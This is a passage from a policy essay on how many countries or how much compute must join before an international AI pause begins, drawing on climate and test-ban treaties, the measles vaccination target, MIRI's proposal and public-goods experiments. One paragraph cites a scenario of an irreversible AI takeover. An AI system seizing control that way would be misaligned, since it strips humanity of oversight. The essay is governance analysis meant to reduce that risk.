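The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications, from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the United States had wanted 90%. At that level, one or two large consumers could have blocked the treaty. The negotiators compromised on two-thirds, a figure that did not come from a calculation about the ozone layer.

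The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This threshold was also negotiated. The United States had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, so they could block the treaty together but not individually. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining industrialized countries could reach 64% with Russia and only 47% without it. Any threshold from 47% to 63% would have made the treaty wait for Russia, which ratified it in late 2004.

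The Paris Agreement again required 55 parties and 55% of emissions to take effect, but it applied the percentage to the whole world's emissions. The United States and China together produced about 38%, so the agreement could have taken effect without either. Climate science does not imply that 55% is enough. The condition also had to be met only once, so the agreement stayed in force when the United States left in 2020. A pause would need a condition that participants keep checking, because a member that leaves can become the most dangerous holdout.

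The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. A country with reactors has some of the knowledge needed for a bomb, so the criterion for listing states is connected to the danger.

But the negotiators also chose the reactor rule because it included India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out. Britain, China and Russia wanted the treaty to depend on all three. India objected and refused to sign. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 required states, including the United States, China and Russia. The other three agreements took effect, but unlike the test ban, they don't deal with a danger that a single country can create.

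The vaccination target for measles is an example of a derived number. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects up to 18 others. If 17 of every 18 people are immune, each infected person infects only one other on average, and the outbreak stops growing. The share that must be immune is 1 − 1/18, or about 94%, and health authorities aim to vaccinate 95%.

Even this number depends on its inputs. If one case infects 12 others, which is at the low end of the usual range, 92% immunity is enough. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of the people who receive them, so reaching 94% immunity requires vaccinating about 97% of people.

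The measles formula also assumes that unvaccinated people are spread evenly through the population. About 94% of kindergartners in Texas had their measles shots in the 2023–24 school year, but only 82% did in Gaines County, which became the center of an outbreak of more than 700 cases in 2025. A compute threshold can fail in the same way if one holdout has most of the computing power allowed outside the pause. The threshold also has less evidence behind it than the vaccine target, because epidemiologists have observed many measles outbreaks but there has been no AI pause to study.

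### MIRI's case for a pause that some countries never join

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, but they do not require every country to sign first. MIRI explains in a separate post how a halt could succeed without every country joining.

The argument starts with the supply of chips. American companies design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading ones, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the coalition, a country outside it could hardly make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and its existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

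Members would also gather their own chips in monitored facilities, which would stop outsiders from renting them for secret training. A non-member with few chips could not complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time, even if it had not agreed to stop.

MIRI would also make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would pay most of the early monitoring costs. Non-members would face trade restrictions, including import bans on their AI services. The Montreal Protocol similarly banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this ban was a main reason participation became almost universal.

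If a non-member came close to superintelligence anyway, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling the hardware. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow such measures against both members and non-members. Its notes compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.

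MIRI concedes that a partial pause has serious dangers:

- A pause without global coverage cannot remove the risk completely.
- The most cautious countries slow down while the reckless ones continue, which raises the risk of war as well as of an AI catastrophe.
- Members could secretly move banned research to countries outside.
- A state that thinks it can win might make a dash for superintelligence. Members unsure of stopping it might then abandon the pause and race.
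- Non-members could improve chips and algorithms until much smaller clusters were enough.
- Companies outside could undercut those inside, which would give companies everywhere a reason to lobby against joining.

Several of these problems could get worse if researchers move to a holdout. David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI research lab, estimates in a remark cited in the draft treaty's notes that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money and compute to develop a frontier model. If he is right, a holdout that hired 40 of them would have more than a quarter of the total.

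The case for partial adoption is convincing when China belongs to the coalition and the holdouts start with few chips. Cutting off new supplies then keeps the holdouts' compute from growing, so a considerably larger share of world compute can safely stay outside the pause. The case is much weaker if China stays outside, because China already has the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, makes some of its own chips and could retaliate against an attack on its data centers.

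One part of MIRI's comparison with nuclear weapons also weakens its case. The post cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue forbidden technology, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The world has survived that failure, but MIRI believes it could not survive a comparable one with superintelligence.

### Four possible conditions

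A share of compute is probably the easiest condition to negotiate, since it is one number and doesn't require naming anyone, but checking it requires knowing the world total as well as how much compute the members have. Stanford HAI puts the total at 17.1 million H100e. But *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites, including some under construction, represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million.

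Much of the difference may be due to growth between the two estimates. Still, a holdout with 2 million H100e has 12% of the lower total and 4.5% of the higher one, so it could be over or under a 5% limit depending on which total is used. Inspecting the largest sites would not establish the world total, because most of the compute is elsewhere.

A condition that names states avoids this counting. Everyone can see whether the United States and China have both joined, and their membership would cover nearly all of today's frontier developers. The drawback is that each named state can block the pause or demand concessions for joining. The list can also become outdated, so one written in 2026 might leave out a country that is a major holdout in 2031. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build data centers, mainly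 because large projects move fastest there.

The pause could instead begin when no state outside it controls more than a set number of H100e. This ceiling follows directly from the safety condition. With the five leading developers as the comparison and compute held constant, the ceiling for a five-year pause is about 980,000 H100e if alpha is 0.5 and 290,000 if it is 0.3. China is above both figures, and each of the twenty small states is below both.

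The ceiling has to cover rented chips and count states that share chips as one holdout. Otherwise a large holdout could divide its compute among friendly governments. The main difficulty is verification, because participants would have to count chips in countries that have not agreed to inspections. If they overlooked a million smuggled chips, the pause could begin too early. A ceiling is also stricter than necessary for a state with many chips and weak developers, although such a state could hire better developers or let someone else use its chips.

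The last option combines named states with a share, for example the United States, China and 90% of world compute. Once the United States and China have joined, countries with another 8% have to join to reach the threshold. The pause then can't start without China, and the share limits how much compute everyone else can pool. China still gets a veto, and the parties still have to agree on how to count compute.

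The next table applies these conditions to three possible situations. A safe condition would prevent the pause from starting in the first two and allow it in the third.

| Condition | China outside with 10% | A new AI power outside with 10% | Twenty weak states outside with 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of world compute | Starts | Starts | Starts |
| 95% of world compute | Does not start | Does not start | Does not start |
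| The United States and China | Does not start | Starts | Starts |
| No holdout above 980,000 H100e | Does not start | Does not start | Starts |
| The United States, China and 90% | Does not start | Starts | Starts |

Only the ceiling gives the right answer in every case. It matches the safety condition best because both concern what the most capable holdout could do. The total also needs a limit if small holdouts are likely to pool their chips or if there are very many of them.

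The combined condition is a reasonable substitute while the United States and China are the only countries with leading developers. It is easier to verify than a ceiling, since it is clear whether the two most important members have joined. Raising its share to 95% would cover the case of a new AI power, but the condition would then no longer need to name China, because 95% could not be reached without China's 10% of world compute.

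Negotiators could also express the ceiling as a list of states that must join. If no holdout may have more than 980,000 H100e, then every state with more than that must join. The treaty could state this rule and list the states it covers, as the test ban did with states that had reactors, but update the list every year. In 2026 the list would probably contain the United States, China and few if any others. A ceiling of 290,000 H100e would make the list longer, and each added government could hold up the pause.

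## Choosing a number when the inputs are uncertain

If the activation threshold is too low, the pause begins while holdouts still have enough compute to reach the danger line too soon. Signers then give up their lead without becoming safer. If the threshold is too high, the pause may never begin, and the frontier moves closer to the danger line while everyone waits for the last signatures. The countries that join last can also demand concessions, because the pause can't start without them.

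Signers can lower a threshold that nobody has met, but they may be unable to repair a pause that a holdout has already broken.

### What research on environmental treaties found

Economists have studied this trade-off in environmental treaties, most of which take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. No authority can force a country to join, and each country is best off if the others cut their pollution and it doesn't. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that treaties under these conditions achieve little when many countries share the resource.

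A minimum number of members helps by making the treaty depend on each signature. In *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, Kohnz (2006) models countries that each decide whether to pollute. Suppose there are ten, and each time one pollutes, it gains 4 but every country, including the polluter, loses 1. If all ten pollute, each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6, and if none does, each has 0. When the treaty needs only nine members, a country that expects the other nine to join can stay out, pollute alone and end up with 4 − 1 = 3. When the treaty needs all ten, it fails if that country stays out. All ten then pollute and the country ends up with −6, so it joins.

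The best minimum in the model is therefore 100%, if every country prefers a world where nobody pollutes to one where everybody does. If some countries gain so much from polluting that they would never join, the best minimum is the lowest one at which the willing countries still join.

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries would agree to a minimum participation rule when they know they will be tempted to stay out of the treaty. In their model, countries first choose the minimum unanimously, then decide whether to join, and then set their emissions. A 100% minimum can keep every country in, but they will all vote for it only under some conditions.

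These results depend on a threat to do nothing if too few countries join. According to *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of a report by the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), that threat is not credible in the vast majority of cases. Treaties also usually have more members than the minimum, so fear of destroying the treaty can't explain why the extra members joined. The IPCC suggests that a minimum may mainly help countries coordinate.

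### What happened in experiments

*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) describes an experiment in which lowering the minimum number of participants did not help. In groups of four, 196 students played ten rounds. In each round, they could join an agreement that committed them to pay all their money into a shared fund. The agreement took effect 57% of the time when all four had to join and 44% of the time when three were enough, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average payments fell significantly, from 13.6 to 9.3 units out of 20, partly because players were less willing to join when the group could manage without them.

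Some groups first tried to get all four members to agree and could settle for three if that failed. After a failed first attempt, they reached agreement less often than groups that had needed only three from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players learned from the failure that somebody intended to benefit without contributing. A conditional pause that starts with a 95% threshold and falls back to 80% after a deadline could have the same problem.

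People also block agreements that would benefit them. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players voted on the minimum number of members an agreement needed. Agreements formed most of the time when the best result required everyone to join, but when it required only half the group, an agreement of the best size formed in 23% of trials. The results fit a model in which some players would rather lose money than let others benefit for free. A legislature might similarly reject a pause that left a rival free to continue, even if the rival had too little compute to be dangerous.

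Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six pay into an account to prevent a disaster. When players knew they needed $120, 90% of groups paid at least that much. When they knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240, 30% did. Narrowing the range halfway through the game to within 10% of $120 raised this to 70%, but narrowing it to within 30% raised it only to 40%. With ten groups in each version, neither increase was statistically significant. Forecasts of the distance to the danger line are much less precise than either of these narrower ranges, so governments may hesitate to commit even if they agree the danger is real.

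### Which assumptions carry over to an AI pause

The temptation to stay out carries over and is probably stronger, since a country outside an AI pause can also take the lead.

The threat to carry on without an agreement may be more believable for AI, since companies in a race would carry on anyway. It is less believable from a government that is willing to slow down alone. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States slow down alone if China refuses a deal, partly in the hope that China will follow. But if China expected the United States to slow down anyway, it would have less reason to join a deal to make that happen.

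The case for a 100% minimum applies to an AI pause only if every country it needs would rather pause together than race. If China preferred a race to a pause that kept it in second place, a threshold that required China would prevent the pause.

Kohnz's model assumes that countries are equally important and that any of them could cast the deciding vote. That doesn't hold for an AI pause, because compute is so concentrated that everyone knows in advance which countries must sign. The experiments also enforced every member's promise automatically, whereas a country that joins a pause might run a covert project.

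### What the last joiner can demand

The Kyoto Protocol shows how a country can gain leverage by joining a treaty late. After the United States refused to ratify, Russia's threat to do the same became "a potent source of bargaining leverage", according to McLean and Stone. Repeated bargaining weakened the agreement and raised the emissions target. *Forging a More Effective Global Climate Treaty* counts seven years of uncertainty before the treaty could take effect. If AI kept progressing at its 2026 speed, it would reach the danger line during a delay that long on most of the forecasts behind G.

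China would have similar leverage over a 95% threshold, and it might ask for access to advanced chips. That would be a dangerous concession, because the chips would speed up China's AI development if it later left the pause.

Countries with less influence may still prefer a high minimum. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favor requiring a large membership. A high minimum protects them from having to stop while larger countries continue.

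Negotiators can also ask members for less. In a model by Lange and Koeke (2013), as negotiators become less sure that countries will ratify, they at first choose a weaker commitment. The equivalent for AI would be a shorter pause, which can be safe with more compute outside it.

### Replacing single inputs with ranges

A single estimate of the tolerated share doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong. An analyst can instead try several values for each uncertain input and calculate how often a given threshold would be safe.

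The example below varies the three inputs that most affect the tolerated share. It keeps the assumptions of a five-year pause, one year each for L and R, and constant compute. It compares holdouts with the five leading developers combined. The input values come from the evidence in earlier sections, but their probabilities are invented.

| Input | 25% probability | 50% probability | 25% probability |
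|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the danger line (G) | 1 year | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| Researchers and automation (q) | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Compute elasticity (alpha) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A reader can run the calculation in a spreadsheet:

1. List the 27 possible combinations in rows 1 to 27, with G in column A, q in column B and alpha in column C.
2. In column D, multiply the probabilities of the three values. The row with all three middle values gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The column should add up to 100%.
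3. In column E, calculate the tolerated share. The formula for row 1 is `=0.305*(A1/(B1*5))^(1/C1)`. The 5 is P + R − L, and 0.305 is the five developers' share of world compute.
4. For each threshold, add up the probabilities of the rows whose tolerated share is at least as large as the share left outside. For 95%, the formula is `=SUMIF(E1:E27,">=0.05",D1:D27)`.

| Threshold | Share left outside | Probability that the safety condition holds |
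|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 90% | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 88% |

With these inputs, a 95% threshold is slightly more likely to fail than to hold, even though the middle values alone give a threshold of 95.1%. Because there are so few values, a small change in the threshold can change the probability that it holds by a lot. Raising it to 95.2% brings in the middle row and lifts that probability from 45% to 58%. Replacing the 27 rows with 10,000 random draws would smooth out these jumps. For example, if every value of G between 1 and 3.5 years were equally likely, the formula for a draw would be `=1+2.5*RAND()`.

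Changing the 5 in the formula to 3, for a three-year pause, raises the probability at 95% from 45% to 75%.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent, which they may not be. If AI is about to automate research, the danger line is probably close and holdouts will probably have plenty of automated help. If the shortest G always goes with the highest q, and the longest G with the lowest q, the probability that a 99% threshold is safe falls from 88% to 81%, while the probability that an 80% threshold is safe rises from 19% to 25%.

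These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that participation stops exactly at the threshold and that one holdout controls everything outside.

### A worked example of the two errors

A higher threshold always makes a pause safer once it begins, so someone who considered only the probability of safety would always choose 100%. The choice also depends on how likely the pause is to begin and how bad each outcome would be.

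All the numbers in this example are invented. The loss is 40 if there is no pause, 60 if holdouts break the pause and 10 if it holds. A pause that holds still has a cost, since people go without the benefits of better AI. The expected loss is:

(chance of no pause × 40) + (chance of a pause × average loss once it begins)

Suppose that, at a 95% threshold, the pause has a 30% chance of beginning and, if it begins, a 15% chance of breaking. The loss is 40 if the pause never begins, 60 if it begins and breaks, and 10 if it begins and holds. The average loss once it begins is then 0.15 × 60 + 0.85 × 10 = 17.5, and the overall expected loss is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 17.5 = 33.25.

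| Threshold | Chance that the pause begins | Chance that it then breaks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 35 |
| 95% | 30% | 15% | 33.25 |
| 99% | 5% | 5% | 38.6 |

The 95% threshold is the best of the three, but its advantage is small. If the chance that a pause with this threshold begins falls from 30% to about 22%, the 80% threshold becomes equally good. At 15%, the expected loss of the 95% threshold rises to about 36.6, and the 80% threshold is better. A diplomat's judgment of whether China will sign could therefore change the choice as easily as a better estimate of alpha.

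The 27-row calculation gives much higher chances of a pause breaking than this example does: 81% at an 80% threshold, 55% at 95% and 12.5% at 99%. With those figures and the same chances of a pause beginning, the expected losses are 45.3, 39.2 and 38.8. The 99% threshold is then slightly better than 95%, and the 80% threshold is worse than no pause. With the losses this example assigns to each outcome, a pause is worth starting only if its chance of breaking is below 60%.

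### Whether a broken pause is worse than none

MIRI argues that one incautious project outside the agreement is enough to undo every member's sacrifice. It expects a halt to fail if only the leading country stops, because the country in second place would catch up and keep going.

The AI Futures Project sees more value in a partial slowdown. For illustration, it supposes that full-speed development would have a 75% chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and that US regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The extra time would go to safety research, and the experience of regulating at home would help if an international deal became possible later.

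The worked example can represent both views by changing the loss from a broken pause and keeping everything else the same.

| Loss from a broken pause | 80% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (it still buys useful time) | 29 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| 40 (it is no better or worse than no pause) | 31 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| 60 (it is worse than no pause) | 35 | 33.25 | 38.6 |

If a holdout only cancels the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a broken pause is no worse than no pause, and the 80% threshold is still the best of the three. The 95% threshold becomes better only when the loss from a broken pause is above about 49, which is roughly a fifth worse than no pause. Supporters of a high threshold therefore have to show that a broken pause does more harm than never pausing.

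One such harm is the higher risk of war that MIRI expects from a partial pause. Another is that members fall behind if they can't restart quickly. Even so, MIRI wants countries to start building a coalition now, because better chips and algorithms make a rogue project harder to stop each year.

The two groups also have different lengths of time in mind. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, while MIRI wants a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely. A low threshold may be good enough for a short slowdown but far too low for the halt MIRI wants.

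### Signs that the threshold was wrong

Once a pause has begun, participants can compare what holdouts do with the inputs behind the threshold. In the reference case, any of these observations would suggest that the threshold was too low:

- A holdout's model passes the paused frontier within the first year, which means that L was too long.
- A year after passing the frontier, a holdout has made more than about five months' worth of progress at the pre-pause speed. Its relative speed is then above the limit of 0.4.
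- The compute needed for a known capability falls sharply. If a paused model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and someone matches it a year later with 10²⁵, efficiency has risen tenfold, faster than the estimated sixfold a year before the pause.
- Investigators find enough uncounted chips to push the compute outside the pause above the tolerated share.
- Participants need more than a year to confirm a suspected violation and respond to it, which means that R was too short.

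Finding no such signs is weaker evidence, because a holdout can keep its best model secret. Participants would need to gather intelligence on data centers, chip purchases and hiring, as well as test public models.

Once the pause has begun, participants could still shorten it, cut the holdouts' supply of chips or tighten the limits on training, but raising the activation threshold would no longer help. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs and chip clusters if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days unless the agreement's council objected.

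Evidence could also show that the threshold was stricter than necessary. If holdouts took three years to reach the paused frontier instead of one and then advanced at a relative speed of 0.4, the pause could safely last seven years instead of five.
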